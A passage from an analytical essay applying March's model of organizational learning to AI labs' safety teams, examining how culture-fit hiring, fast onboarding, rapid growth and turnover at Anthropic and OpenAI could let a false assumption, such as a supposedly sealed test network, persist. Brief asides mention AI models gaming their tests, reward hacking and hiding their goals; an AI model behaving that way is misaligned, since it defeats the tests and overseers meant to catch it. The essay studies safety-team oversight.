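Shared beliefs can also hold a group of dissenters together. Kavanagh describes a real organization that March set up, the School of Social Sciences at the University of California, Irvine, where he was dean until 1969. It hired about 45 staff between 1965 and 1968, nearly as many as there are members in the simulation. March deliberately looked for variety, but in Kavanagh's account most recruits were young academics committed to studying society mathematically and across disciplines. Over time they split into groups with very different ideas about how to do it. One professor, Arnold Binder, proposed a program on social problems, which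 March first backed and then rejected within two weeks. Binder later left the school and founded a separate unit.

March's simulated organization always moves from disagreement to agreement, but his real university department moved the other way. One department in the 1960s, known largely through interviews decades later, is weak evidence about AI labs, but it does show that people who work together don't always converge. To the extent that groups within a lab keep their own views, fast socialization does less damage than the model predicts. But Binder's case also shows that dissenters can keep their views by moving elsewhere, where they no longer correct the people they disagreed with.

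### Rank

In March's model, all members who know more than the code have an equal vote. At a lab, the head of a team has more say than a new engineer over what goes into a risk report. Rodan tested one form of hierarchy by letting length of service decide, some or all of the time, who could influence the code. When reality stayed fixed, giving length of service some weight did little harm, because long-serving members had absorbed a code that was mostly right. When it was the only criterion, the organization learned nothing. In a changing environment, learning fell steadily as length of service counted for more.

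Under a rule of this kind, fast socialization is much more likely to erase a newcomer's knowledge before the team can learn from it. Suppose new engineers can't change the code until the team starts to take them seriously, after five periods. With p = 0.1, an engineer has a 59 percent chance of still holding a given doubt by then. With p = 0.5 the chance is 3 percent, and with p = 0.9 it is one in 100,000.

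Hierarchy can also work in a dissenter's favor. A manager who takes the engineer's question seriously can order a check of the network even if everyone else thinks it's a waste of time, whereas March's majority rule doesn't allow one person to overrule the rest. The hypothesis is therefore stronger for junior recruits whom nobody senior listens to, and weaker for recruits who arrive in senior positions or find a senior ally.

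### Recruits who have learned the same things

In March's model, newcomers bring random beliefs that are independent of one another. Recruits to a safety team may have taken the same courses and read the same papers, so their beliefs may not be independent. Suppose a team hires ten people, each with an independent one-in-three chance of having the right answer to some question, as in March's model. The chance that none of them has it is about 2 percent. If all ten instead learned the same answer from the same source, and that answer has a one-in-three chance of being right, the chance that none of them is right rises to 67 percent.

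In those cases, the recruits have no correct belief for slow socialization to preserve. In the remaining third, all ten recruits are right, and the team will find them harder to ignore than a lone engineer. Shared training therefore makes blind spots more likely but the speed of socialization less important. If the training is wrong on many points, slow socialization could even make matters worse, as it did when Chanda and colleagues gave members too many false beliefs.

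## Hiring for cultural fit

A lab's hiring choices partly determine how much recruits resemble one another and the team they join. In March's program, by contrast, each member who leaves is replaced by someone with random beliefs. March points out that the benefits of turnover depend on this rule, and that hiring people closer to the code "would significantly reduce the efficiency of turnover as a source of exploration".

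March didn't simulate that kind of hiring, so the remark is a deduction from the model rather than a simulation result, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the code is right on 27 questions and wrong on three. A random recruit has a one-in-three chance of being right on each of the three, and so brings, on average, one correct answer that the code lacks. Now suppose the organization hires only people who share 80 percent of the code's answers, with their other answers split evenly between the opposite view and no view. Each of them brings an average of 0.3 correct answers that the code lacks, so it takes more than three of them to contribute as much as one random recruit.

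Selection also acts earlier than socialization. Someone can ask a newcomer about their doubts in the first week, however quickly those doubts would otherwise disappear, but not if the lab never hired that person.

The same rules also give a reason to hire for fit. A random recruit is right on about ten questions, compared with the code's 27, and so has no influence on the code at first. A recruit who agrees with the code on everything except one of its three errors is more accurate than the code and can influence it from the first day. The most useful recruit therefore shares nearly all of the organization's true beliefs and differs where it is wrong. But a lab can't select for that difference, because it doesn't know where it is wrong.

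### Twenty hires and one false assumption

An example with invented numbers shows how much selection could matter. Suppose a safety team wrongly believes its test network is sealed, and 10 percent of job candidates would doubt it. If the team hires 20 people without regard to this doubt, the chance that at least one of them has it is 1 − 0.9^20, or 0.88. If screening cuts the share of doubters among those hired to 2 percent, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98^20, or 0.33. At 2 percent, the team would need to hire more than 100 people to get back to 0.88.

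Only a severe screen has so large an effect. For doubters to fall from 10 percent of candidates to 2 percent of hires, they must pass at less than a fifth of everyone else's rate. If they pass at half everyone else's rate, they make up about 5 percent of hires, and the chance of hiring at least one is 0.66.

Hiring a doubter doesn't guarantee that the team will correct its error, since the doubter may give in first. Jo's simplified model makes it possible to combine the two effects. Suppose the 20 people all join at once, and the code and all the existing staff are wrong. Let d be the share of hires who doubt the assumption. The probability that the code first gets a chance to learn after t failed periods is q(1 − q)^t, and by then any one of the hires is still a doubter with probability d(1 − p)^t. The chance that the team ever corrects the error is therefore the sum, over t = 0, 1, 2 and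 so on, of

q(1 − q)^t × [1 − (1 − d(1 − p)^t)^20]

With q = 0.5, this gives:

| | Slow socialization (p = 0.1) | Fast socialization (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of hires doubt | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| 2% of hires doubt | 0.31 | 0.18 |

A team that hires without the screen and socializes people fast is more likely to correct its error than one that screens and socializes them slowly. With the screen, slower socialization can't raise the chance of correction above 0.33, because two times out of three nobody arrives with the doubt. If real screening were anything like this severe, it would be a bigger problem for a lab than the pace of its onboarding.

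All of this depends on doubters being less likely to pass. If the lab selects on values unrelated to the doubt, doubters pass at the same rate as everyone else and the figure stays at 0.88.

But a screen can remove a doubt that no interviewer asks about. Suppose half of the candidates come from the AI safety community, where 2 percent would doubt the network, and half come from elsewhere, including corporate security, where 18 percent would, so the overall share is still 10 percent. Candidates from the community have spent years discussing the lab's mission, so four-fifths of them pass an interview about values, compared with one-fifth of the others. About 5 percent of the people hired are then doubters, and the chance of hiring at least one falls from 0.88 to 0.66. If the doubt were equally common in both groups, the interview would not change the share of doubters among the people hired.

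Hiring for cultural fit could also make a blind spot less likely. A lab that prefers candidates who worry about AI might hire more people who suspect a model of hiding its goals. If such people made up 20 percent of hires instead of 10, the chance of getting at least one among 20 hires would rise to 0.99. So the same values interview could protect a team against one blind spot while making another more likely.

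### What the labs look for

Anthropic's screening for values has drawn more attention than any other lab's. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), every candidate has a culture interview with an employee nominated to conduct it. One applicant recalled being asked how they would react if Anthropic gave up on AI on safety grounds, making its stock worthless. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said that the company has had a culture interview "since day one", but two former employees told Axios that the stock question was added later.

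Neither question is about a test network or any other technical assumption, but the stock question does have a factual premise, that AI could turn out to be dangerous enough to justify giving up the business. A candidate who considers this far-fetched will probably give a less convincing answer than one who has thought about it for years, even if both would make the same sacrifice. The interview may therefore select for a belief about AI as well as a value.

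That belief is hardly a disadvantage on a safety team. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic acknowledges concern about existential risk even "within our organization" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Such a company is unlikely to screen people out merely because they worry about AI.

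How interviewers use their discretion is harder to assess. A former employee told Axios that the company suggests questions but doesn't fully script them. Interviewers could therefore be influenced by shared tastes and styles of self-presentation, which Rivera studied at elite professional service firms, but Axios' account doesn't show that these affect the outcome. On the anonymous workplace site Blind, one candidate wrote that they told the interviewer they wouldn't be happy to see the stock go to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. This is one person's impression, and it concerns money rather than a disagreement about facts.

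Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, also says the company interviews to find thoughtful people with diverse expertise. About half of the technical staff had no earlier experience in machine learning, and about half have PhDs. These figures aren't specific to the safety team, but they suggest that the company hires people with different training. March saw some value in newcomers who don't know a field's settled opinions. He quoted the scientist Michael Polanyi, who said he would never have conceived one of his theories if he had known more about the major developments then under way in physics, and that his ideas survived their early days because he didn't yet know the powerful but false objections to them.

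Employees with varied expertise can still share the same outlook. In *The Cult of Anthropic*, Palazzolo describes the company's employees as perhaps the most ideologically devoted at any model developer, and suggests that its recruiting process is one of the less discussed reasons. Varied expertise probably matters more for catching a false assumption about a network, because an engineer can be devoted to the mission and still know from experience that supposedly isolated networks often aren't. But a uniformly devoted staff is a greater risk when the assumption is that the lab's own judgment deserves trust, because questioning it depends more on varied outlooks.

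### Who applies in the first place

Candidates also screen labs. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* is an essay on how a company can take risks that its staff would reject. In a comment on the essay, leogao, who works at OpenAI, guesses that selective hiring is "very real", mainly because many people who worry about human extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and says that others who care a lot become stressed and leave. By leogao's estimate, the vast majority of those who work there don't regard extinction from advanced AI as a serious possibility. This is one employee's impression of a large company, and it covers all staff, not only those who work on safety.

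If it is roughly right, OpenAI has lost some doubters without any interviewer rejecting them. Another participant in the discussion argued that a company could still be responsible for this, because people who don't feel welcome stop applying. The lab's rejection records would not include these people.

Anthropic may lose a different group, researchers who think the company itself is dangerous. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". People who believe that are unlikely to apply. Applicants will tend to believe both that AI is dangerous and that Anthropic is a good place to deal with the danger. Their concern about AI should make them more willing to doubt a reassuring test result, but their confidence in the company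 could make them less willing to doubt the people who produced it.

One commenter on the essay found it worrying that employees at so many AI companies think their own company would use its power better than whichever company would replace it. If the staff of two labs each believe their own lab is safer, at least one group is wrong. Neither is likely to find out by asking colleagues who joined because they believed the same thing.

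The essay also includes a toy example in which selection produces a false consensus without any pressure to conform. In the example, a decision carries a 10 percent chance of extinction. People's estimates of the risk vary at random, and the company hires only those who consider it low enough to accept. All of its employees then sincerely but wrongly believe that the decision is good.

Suppose that of 100 candidates, 25 put the risk at 2 percent, 50 at 10 percent and 25 at 18 percent. Their average estimate, 10 percent, is correct. If the company hires only people whose estimate is below 5 percent, everyone in a staff survey will answer 2 percent. The hiring rule produces this agreement, which could be mistaken for strong evidence. This is relevant to METR's objection to a risk report that relied on a small survey of Anthropic employees. Even if every respondent answers honestly and independently,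 the survey can be biased by who became an employee, and surveying more employees wouldn't remove that bias.

Hiring for cultural fit can be used to explain too much. The discussion under the essay raises the possibility that selection for a belief could be hidden in judgments about "culture fit", or be a correlation that nobody intended. It also includes a warning that whenever a study finds no sign of selection, somebody can reply that the real mechanism is more indirect. Anyone who claims that fit screening creates blind spots should therefore name the belief and show that people who hold it are less likely to apply or to pass the screening.

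### Why labs screen anyway

The labs have serious reasons to care about what their staff value. Nolan reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI primarily because they felt its leadership wasn't taking safety seriously enough. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of other people it affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. That would be difficult with employees who cared only about the stock price.

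The amount of money involved makes this more pressing. Dario Amodei is reportedly concerned that Anthropic's enormous financial incentives could make it harder to retain people who are genuinely committed to the mission (Fortune, 2026). The company's S-1 also warns that losing its culture as it grows could harm the business, according to Human Resources Director's *Anthropic IPO filing flags talent and AI vendor risks for HR leaders* (2026). Amodei has said that he spends a third or perhaps 40 percent of his time on culture, and Fortune reports that he wants everyone working toward the same mission. On its careers page, Anthropic says that a shared mission builds trust and lets staff act quickly together.

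Screening for commitment could help a team find its blind spots. An engineer who stands to make a lot of money from the next release has a reason to hope that the test network is sealed, and people are often slow to check what they hope is true. If the culture interview turns away candidates who care mainly about money, it removes one source of false confidence.

It isn't clear how well an interview can screen for cultural fit. Axios, citing Bloomberg, reports that some candidates spend thousands of dollars on private coaches or on practice interviews with engineers from leading AI companies. A well-prepared candidate can presumably guess which answer to the stock question an interviewer would prefer. If coaching works, the screen has less effect on the values of the people hired, but it also narrows their range of beliefs less.

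Leogao says that keeping a culture together takes constant effort once a company has more than about ten people, and that hiring is much harder for a company that accepts only people who share its aims. At OpenAI, recent arrivals from Google or Amazon cluster into what leogao calls "little googletowns and amazontowns". A lab with such groups has more variety than its official values suggest. But this variety does little for a safety team if the team is itself one of the groups and the people with different habits work elsewhere.

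Reliability may be another reason to hire similar people. In a separate model in the same paper, March treats an organization's performance as a random draw from a distribution with an average and a spread. Hiring people with unusual skills or attitudes might raise both. A wider spread helps an organization competing for first place but hurts one that mainly needs to avoid coming last. A safety team looks more like the second case, because one disaster would outweigh many excellent reports.

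This argument works only if a more varied staff makes the team's results more variable, but variety may make results less variable when team members check each other's work. Suppose three reviewers each have a 10 percent chance of missing a flaw. All three will miss it once in 1,000 times if their mistakes are independent, but once in ten if they think so alike that they always make the same mistakes. The uniform team might still write more consistent reports from month to month, which would make it look more reliable until a missed flaw had consequences.

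### Where safety staff come from

A lab could hire a safety team that shares the same assumptions without screening for culture, if the applicants had already learned those assumptions in the same community. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many of them from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Effective altruists came to see AI as one of the most neglected dangers to humanity.

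Newcomers to the field often enter through a small set of programs. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians into the field, recommends MATS and SPAR, which pair newcomers with mentors for a first research project. It also lists research institutes, many of which run long fellowships or visitor programs. Such mentoring socializes researchers before a lab hires them. A researcher who has spent months learning which questions the field considers settled may arrive at a lab already agreeing with much of its cultural code. Even slow, gentle onboarding could then preserve little disagreement.

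The most direct study of this community is *Fieldbuilding and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, an ethnography (a study based on close observation). Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined the community's online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. According to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), the community gains influence from close-knit networks and shared jargon, and it relies heavily on trust and reputation. Ahmed and colleagues also identified a risk of epistemic monoculture, in which people come to share the same beliefs and ways of judging evidence.

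In the engineer's case, colleagues may rely on reputation, accepting that a network is sealed because they know and respect the person who built it. If they all know the same people, they will all make the same mistake. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code of conduct that would require researchers to document their claims and disclose adversarial test results, so that outsiders could challenge the claims. Such rules could reduce the damage from a monoculture without changing hiring. But a monoculture in a community's public debates doesn't prove there is one inside a lab's safety team, and the ethnography didn't test whether shared beliefs had caused anyone to miss an error.

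*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that other scholars criticized the field's ties to effective altruism and related movements more broadly, for fostering ideological homogeneity and excluding outsiders. They also objected that a focus on technology had led the field to neglect complex social effects. The field has since broadened to include research on AI governance and system safety, which studies whole systems rather than the model alone. That should bring in more people who would think to ask how a test environment connects to everything around it.

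A shared research agenda can also direct people's attention, whatever their politics or philosophy. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces much of the technical field to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five problems: negative side effects, reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the designers wanted), supervising AI at scale, exploring safely and coping with unfamiliar conditions. These are mostly questions about how an AI system learns and behaves. Someone who learned the field from this list might be quicker than a former corporate security engineer to suspect that a model is gaming its test, but slower to ask who last checked the firewall.

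Early recruitment is a weaker guide to Anthropic now that it has more than 5,000 employees, many of whom must have come from elsewhere. Human Resources Director also reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical departments has fallen from 21 to 14 percent since early 2025. Experienced recruits have had longer to form their own views, which helps if they formed them in different industries but not if they all come from a few rival labs. The accounts above concern Anthropic and OpenAI and may not apply to Google DeepMind.

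A lab could keep some independent doubts without abandoning its values interview or its usual sources of recruits. In the earlier illustration, a team that hires all 20 people from the safety community has a 0.33 chance of getting at least one who doubts the network. If five of the 20 come from outside the community, the chance rises to 0.73, and those five could still share all of the lab's values.

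A lab could also measure whether its culture interview screens out skeptics. Before the interview, it could ask candidates for factual estimates, such as how often a test environment that its builders call isolated turns out to have an outside connection. It would hide the answers from the interviewers and later compare the answers of candidates who passed with those of candidates who failed. If skeptical candidates passed as often as trusting ones, the interview wouldn't be filtering out that doubt, although the comparison would miss skeptics who never applied.

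## The speed of onboarding

A recruit who still has a doubt after passing the interviews can lose it in the first few months at work. How quickly that happens is hard to observe, because March's p refers to what members believe, while a manager hears what a new engineer says about the test network.

March's rates also have no units, and his assumptions look strong once units are added. If a period lasts a month, p = 0.9 means that only one in a million of a newcomer's disagreements with the code lasts six months, and few people are that pliable. If half of the disagreements last that long, the monthly rate is about 0.11, and if one in ten does, it is about 0.32. A rate of 0.32 per month is the same as 0.9 per half-year, so the same newcomer can look like a slow learner to a team that follows up on doubts every month and a fast one to a team that reviews its assumptions twice a year.

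A lab could measure how quickly recruits adopt the team's views. In the first week, each recruit would privately answer 20 factual questions about the team's tests, such as whether the test network has a route to the internet, and would answer them again after three and six months. Recruits would note the reason for any answer that had changed to match the team's view. If the reason was usually a check that somebody ran, they would be learning something from the team, but if they often couldn't name a reason, the team should worry. The first set of answers would also be a record of doubts that recruits later dropped.

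### A newcomer who couldn't win the argument

Former employees' memories are weaker evidence than such records, but they show what adopting a lab's beliefs can be like. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes his junior job at the company between October 2022 and May 2023. About 40 people worked in the office when he started. By November, he thought Anthropic's main research on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) didn't make sense. The company was building helpful, honest and harmless assistants, and he couldn't see how that approach would scale.

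He decided to be more open-minded because his colleagues were brilliant, the leadership responded well to criticism and the company took an empirical approach. He also knew from earlier research that he liked his own grand theories too much. These are sensible reasons to defer to a team, but none is evidence about whether the approach would scale. The engineer who accepts that a network is sealed because an experienced partner built it reasons in much the same way.

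In mid-December, Vendrov again had a gut feeling that the company wasn't doing what mattered, but he couldn't win any of the arguments and resolved to find stronger evidence. He had kept the doubt through his first months, which suggests a low p. Nothing in his account indicates that it changed the company's view, which suggests a low q on this question, though he may have been wrong. Nobody could quickly check whether a method would work for systems that didn't exist yet, so the question came down to argument. Established staff had presumably had more practice at that argument than a newcomer.

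Newcomers can also learn what a group expects without anyone explaining it. Vendrov remembers somebody saying at lunch that everyone was there because they worried about existential risk. A teammate answered that some of them were there to build cool things. There was an awkward pause, and the subject changed. That exchange was about motives, so the team lost no technical knowledge, but if a question about the test network met a similar pause, the team could miss its only warning of a problem.

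Vendrov cautions that he wrote from memory, that his account overrepresents emotionally intense moments, and that he has very little idea what the company is like now.

### A belief that looked different from outside

Some employees keep their doubts for a long time and still underestimate how much their surroundings affect their judgment. Zarkesh (2026) describes this in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published on November 26, about three months after quitting Anthropic. Zarkesh had worked there for nearly two years, joining in October 2024 to research reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and later leading an internal research infrastructure team.

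Zarkesh left partly because of doubts that Anthropic's existence made the world better. Those doubts grew during hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, people in AI safety and journalists. Zarkesh appreciated "the extent of my own motivated reasoning" (accepting arguments because their conclusions are welcome) only after these conversations.

According to Zarkesh, Anthropic justifies pushing AI forward largely on the grounds that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. A more charitable view of OpenAI would make Anthropic's own speed harder to defend, so the company has an incentive to stay pessimistic about OpenAI. Its staff have a personal incentive too, because people who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm. Zarkesh adds that biases are particularly hard to recognize when intelligent, well-intentioned people share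 them.

This differs from March's simulation, where members copy the code and have no stake in the answer. Slower onboarding won't much help people who hold on to a belief because giving it up would be painful. The problem may even get worse with time, since someone who has spent years on a project has more to lose by concluding that it was harmful. Talking to people who didn't have that stake seems to have helped Zarkesh.

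The letter is one person's testimony, and it concerns a belief about rival companies, not about whether a safety test works. The people Zarkesh met after leaving have shared beliefs of their own, so part of the change could be a second socialization rather than a recovery from the first. Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with a great deal, including moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Few others can confirm or contradict the experience because, as Zarkesh notes, not many people leave the company.

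### Learning to report what looks wrong

The rival hypothesis is most persuasive here because newcomers learn habits as well as answers. If a team quickly teaches everyone to report anything odd, it doesn't depend on recruits who arrive with the right doubt, because anyone who sees something strange can raise a new doubt.

Suppose ten people see a log that shows traffic leaving a supposedly sealed network. If each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that anyone does is 40 percent. If the team has taught them to report oddities, raising each person's chance to 50 percent, somebody almost certainly will. None of the ten needs to have been right about the network beforehand, or to be better informed than the rest of the team.

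A shared rule can also protect junior staff. If everyone accepts that unexplained traffic is reason to stop a test, a new engineer can stop one on the first day. Without that agreement, the engineer has to persuade someone senior that the traffic matters, and could easily lose the argument, as Vendrov did.

But people report only what strikes them as odd, and someone who is sure the network is sealed may dismiss the log. Suppose fast socialization raises the chance that an engineer reports an oddity they have noticed from 20 to 90 percent, but lowers the chance that they notice it from 40 to 10 percent. The overall chance of a report barely changes, from 8 to 9 percent. If the chance of noticing falls only to 20 percent, the chance of a report more than doubles, to 18 percent. Much of the disagreement between the two hypotheses is therefore about how far a shared belief reduces what people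 notice. Even engineers who report every oddity they notice will find nothing to report in the logs of an open network that no model has yet used to reach the internet.

Vendrov's memories give the rival hypothesis some support. He calls the leadership very responsive to criticism and recalls a co-founder complaining on the company's Slack that a sushi evening at the office had set the wrong tone. A newcomer who sees a founder criticize the company in front of everyone may feel free to do the same. But Vendrov also gave this responsiveness as one reason for setting his doubts aside. If leaders are known to listen, a newcomer can reasonably assume that somebody has already raised the obvious objections, so leaders could end up hearing fewer of them.

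### How new the staff are

Both hypotheses assume that a lab has enough established staff to pass on its beliefs and habits, which is far from obvious at Anthropic. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), the company's registration filing shows that it had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, up from about 940 at the end of 2024.

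Headcounts set a minimum for the share of newcomers. People who have been at a company for more than a year must have been among its staff a year ago. If the headcount has risen from A to B since then, at most A of the B employees can have more than a year's service, so the share with less is at least

1 − A/B

Departures push the share higher, because the company also has to replace the people who left.

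The most recent growth figure comes from Anthropic's study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which states that the company "has tripled in size in the last year" (quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior*, 2026). At least two-thirds of its employees had therefore been there for less than a year, or 70 percent if a tenth of the earlier staff had left in that time.

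Growth of this kind isn't new. The Information reported similar growth at Anthropic in 2023, and a doubling at OpenAI. Pasricha, in *Anthropic*, put Anthropic's staff at more than 2,000 in November 2025. Together, the figures imply the following:

| Lab and period | Change in staff | Minimum share who joined in the period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 85 to 300 | 72% | The Information |
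| Anthropic, 2024 | 300 to 940 | 68% | Pasricha; EconoTimes |
| Anthropic, January to November 2025 | 940 to over 2,000 | 53% | EconoTimes; Pasricha |
| Anthropic, year to October 2026 | tripled | 67% | Token Runner |
| OpenAI, February to late 2023 | 375 to 770 | 51% | The Information |

Outside estimates of Anthropic's headcount don't all agree. Palazzolo, in *Anthropic*, put it at around 3,000 in May 2026, and Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* put it at 4,747 in June. The lower number was probably out of date. Revelio Labs also counted 617 employees in 2023, about twice as many as The Information did. But even its estimate of 146 percent growth in the latest year would mean that at least 59 percent of the staff had joined during that year.

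The investor Paul Kedrosky has estimated that the median Anthropic employee has been there for roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If a company grows steadily and nobody leaves, the median tenure equals the time it takes to double, since half of the staff have joined since it was half as big. Anthropic grew from 940 to 5,300 employees in 21 months, so it doubled about every 8.4 months, which is nearly the same as Kedrosky's estimate.

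These numbers cover whole companies, and safety teams may be more stable. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring in sales, finance and recruiting had outpaced technical hiring, and Token Runner reports that the technical share of staff fell from 61 to 56 percent. If that drop happened during the year the company tripled in size, the technical staff still grew about 2.75-fold, and at least 64 percent of them were new. The OpenAI figures are three years old, so they are weak evidence about the company today.

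Ellis and Bauer put the move from outsider to insider at about a year. By that yardstick, most people at Anthropic aren't insiders yet.

### When newcomers outnumber their teachers

Rapid growth brings in fresh doubts. Suppose, as in the hiring example, that 10 percent of recruits doubt the test network. Each doubter gives in with probability p per month, nobody leaves, and the team grows by a factor of G each month. The share of doubters on the team, s, then settles at a constant level. If the team had N members last month,

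sGN = s(1 − p)N + 0.1(G − 1)N

The left side is the number of doubters this month. The right side adds last month's doubters who haven't given in to the doubters among the new hires. Solving for s gives

s = 0.1(G − 1) / (G − 1 + p)

G is about 1.096 for a team that triples in a year and 1.008 for one that grows by 10 percent. The last column below counts only doubters who have been on the team for at least five months, in case colleagues don't take newcomers seriously before then.

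| Growth per year | p per month | Doubters, share of team | Doubters with five months' service, share of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripling | 0.1 | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| Tripling | 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.03% |
| 10 percent | 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 10 percent | 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.005% |

A team that triples in size and socializes people fast has more than twice as many doubters as one that grows by 10 percent and socializes them slowly. But nearly all of the fast-growing team's doubters have only just arrived. If teams ignore people for their first five months, the slow-growing team has over ten times as many doubters whom it listens to. A fast-growing lab can therefore learn from many newcomers' doubts, provided that somebody asks about them early.

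Growth can also lower p itself, because established employees have limited time to teach newcomers. A company that triples in a year has two newcomers for each established employee, while one that grows by 10 percent has ten established employees for each newcomer. If every established employee can spare two hours a week, each newcomer gets one hour of attention at the first company and 20 at the second. Three former Anthropic employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to maintain its safety-conscious culture as it grew. *Anthropic*, by Guo, Ao and colleagues, reports that Dario Amodei said the company had grown from about 300 to 950 people in less than a year and then intentionally slowed hiring to maintain quality. The company has since grown more than fivefold.

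Weaker teaching doesn't necessarily help a lab catch errors, because established staff who have less time to teach also have less time to listen. In Jo's formula for a single dissenter, the truth survives 67 percent of the time when p and q are both 0.5. If growth weakens only teaching and halves p, this rises to 80 percent, but if it weakens only listening and halves q, it falls to 40 percent. Halving both gives 57 percent, so a lab that gets equally worse at teaching and listening is somewhat more likely to keep its error.

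Employees seem to have little time to listen to newcomers. Wilmers and colleagues report that human attention has become the bottleneck for work done by AI agents at Anthropic. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Token Runner adds that the median employee spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier. A newcomer's question about a test network that has never caused trouble has to compete for attention with this reading and these meetings.

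Newcomers may also ask their colleagues fewer questions. Anthropic found that its staff had started going to Claude first with questions they used to ask each other, and some reported fewer opportunities for mentorship. One said that junior people didn't come with questions as often. If the new engineer asks a colleague, "Who last checked the network?", the colleague learns that the engineer is unsure and may start to wonder too. If Claude answers the question from the team's documents instead, the engineer gets the team's view within seconds and nobody else learns of the doubt. In that case p could stay high, however few teachers there are, while q falls.

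Growth can also leave people holding a belief without knowing the reason for it. For example, a team's first members might assume that their network is sealed because one of them checked an early version. When two-thirds of the staff are new, a recruit who asks a random colleague will probably reach someone who also heard it secondhand. That colleague can repeat the conclusion but may not know that the check covered a network the team no longer uses.

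Whom a lab hires affects both rates. Token Runner reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires has dropped from 27 to 9 percent. Experienced recruits are probably harder to talk out of a view, and colleagues may take them seriously sooner. But Wilmers and colleagues also found that hiring managers increasingly emphasize autonomy and judgment relative to technical domain expertise. An independent-minded recruit who has never secured a corporate network has less reason to suspect that the lab's network is insecure.

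The two hypotheses make opposite predictions about growth, which could help to tell them apart. If newcomers' fresh doubts matter most, a lab should find more of its errors when it is growing quickly, and recent recruits should find more than their share. If a shared habit of reporting matters most, rapid growth should make errors harder to find, because many of the staff haven't yet picked up the habit, and long-serving employees should find more than their share. A lab could look up how long the person who first questioned each mistaken assumption had worked there, but it would need to compare the result with the tenure of its whole safety team. If two-thirds of the team have been there for less than a year and they find two-thirds of the errors, they are no better at finding errors than their colleagues.

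## Turnover and a changing technology

Even a lab that isn't growing gets newcomers when it replaces people who leave. March's simulated organization never grows, so replacement is its only source of new beliefs. Each period, every member leaves with probability u, the turnover rate, and a recruit with random beliefs replaces anyone who leaves. At u = 0.1, an organization of 50 gets about five new members per period.

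### Turnover when the facts stay the same

March found that turnover consistently lowers members' average knowledge, because long-serving members have absorbed more of the code than the recruits who replace them. The effect on the code itself depends on how fast members learn. With slow socialization, more turnover made the code less accurate after 20 periods, but with fast socialization, moderate turnover made it more accurate.

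When socialization is fast, established members soon agree with the code about almost everything, so only recruits can still correct it. Recruits know less than the people they replace, but what those people knew is already in the code. When socialization is slow, established members still disagree with the code, so the organization needs less disagreement from recruits. Many established members also leave before they have learned enough for their beliefs to be more accurate than the code.

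The cost of turnover is easiest to see in Jo's simplified model. Once the code is right about a question whose answer never changes, the share of members who are also right settles at

[p + (½ − p)u] / [p + (1 − p)u]

With u = 0.1, the share of staff who hold the correct belief is 95 percent under fast socialization (p = 0.9) and 74 percent under slow socialization (p = 0.1). So if a team has correctly learned that one of its tests is unreliable, about a quarter of its staff will still trust that test at any given time under slow socialization.

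But turnover keeps errors from becoming permanent. Once the last dissenter has given in, only a newcomer can correct the code, and one with the right answer eventually arrives, though the wait can be long. With one member and learning rates of p = q = 0.5, correcting the code under Jo's rules takes an average of 32 periods if everyone starts out wrong and u is 0.1, and 152 periods if u is 0.02. Half of Jo's recruits have the right answer, so a safety team whose recruits rarely doubt the test network would wait much longer.

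Turnover can also remove a dissenter the team already has. Jo examined the first two periods for a single member who starts out right while the code is wrong. If the code learns quickly, the organization does best with no turnover. If the code learns slowly and the member quickly adopts the code's belief, it does best by replacing the member every period. Between these extremes, the gain from turnover can be tiny. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, the best turnover rate is about 0.42, which raises the chance that the member is right after two periods from 51 to 52 percent.

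### When the facts change

March also let reality change. Each of the 30 answers had a 2 percent chance of switching in each period, which made true beliefs about it false and vice versa. With no turnover, the code's knowledge rose to a moderate level, then fell to zero, which is no better than guessing, and fluctuated around that level.

The decline happens because the organization stops learning once everyone agrees, while the facts continue to change. Suppose the members and the code agree, and 27 of their 30 answers are right. They keep the same answers, but after 17 more periods an average of 21 are still right, and after 50 periods only 16 or 17.

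When March set turnover at 10 percent per period, the code's knowledge stayed at a moderate level indefinitely. Recruits' beliefs don't depend on what used to be true, so some recruits are right where the code is out of date.

March plotted only those two turnover rates, but Jo worked out the best one for a special case. The organization has one member, p and q are both 0.5, and v is the chance per period that the program draws the true answer again at random. Half of these draws leave the answer as it was, so March's 2 percent corresponds to v = 0.04. The turnover rate that makes the member right most often in the long run is

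u* = [√(2v(v + 3)(3v + 1)) − v² − 3v] / (2 + 3v − v²)

The last column below follows from the same rules.

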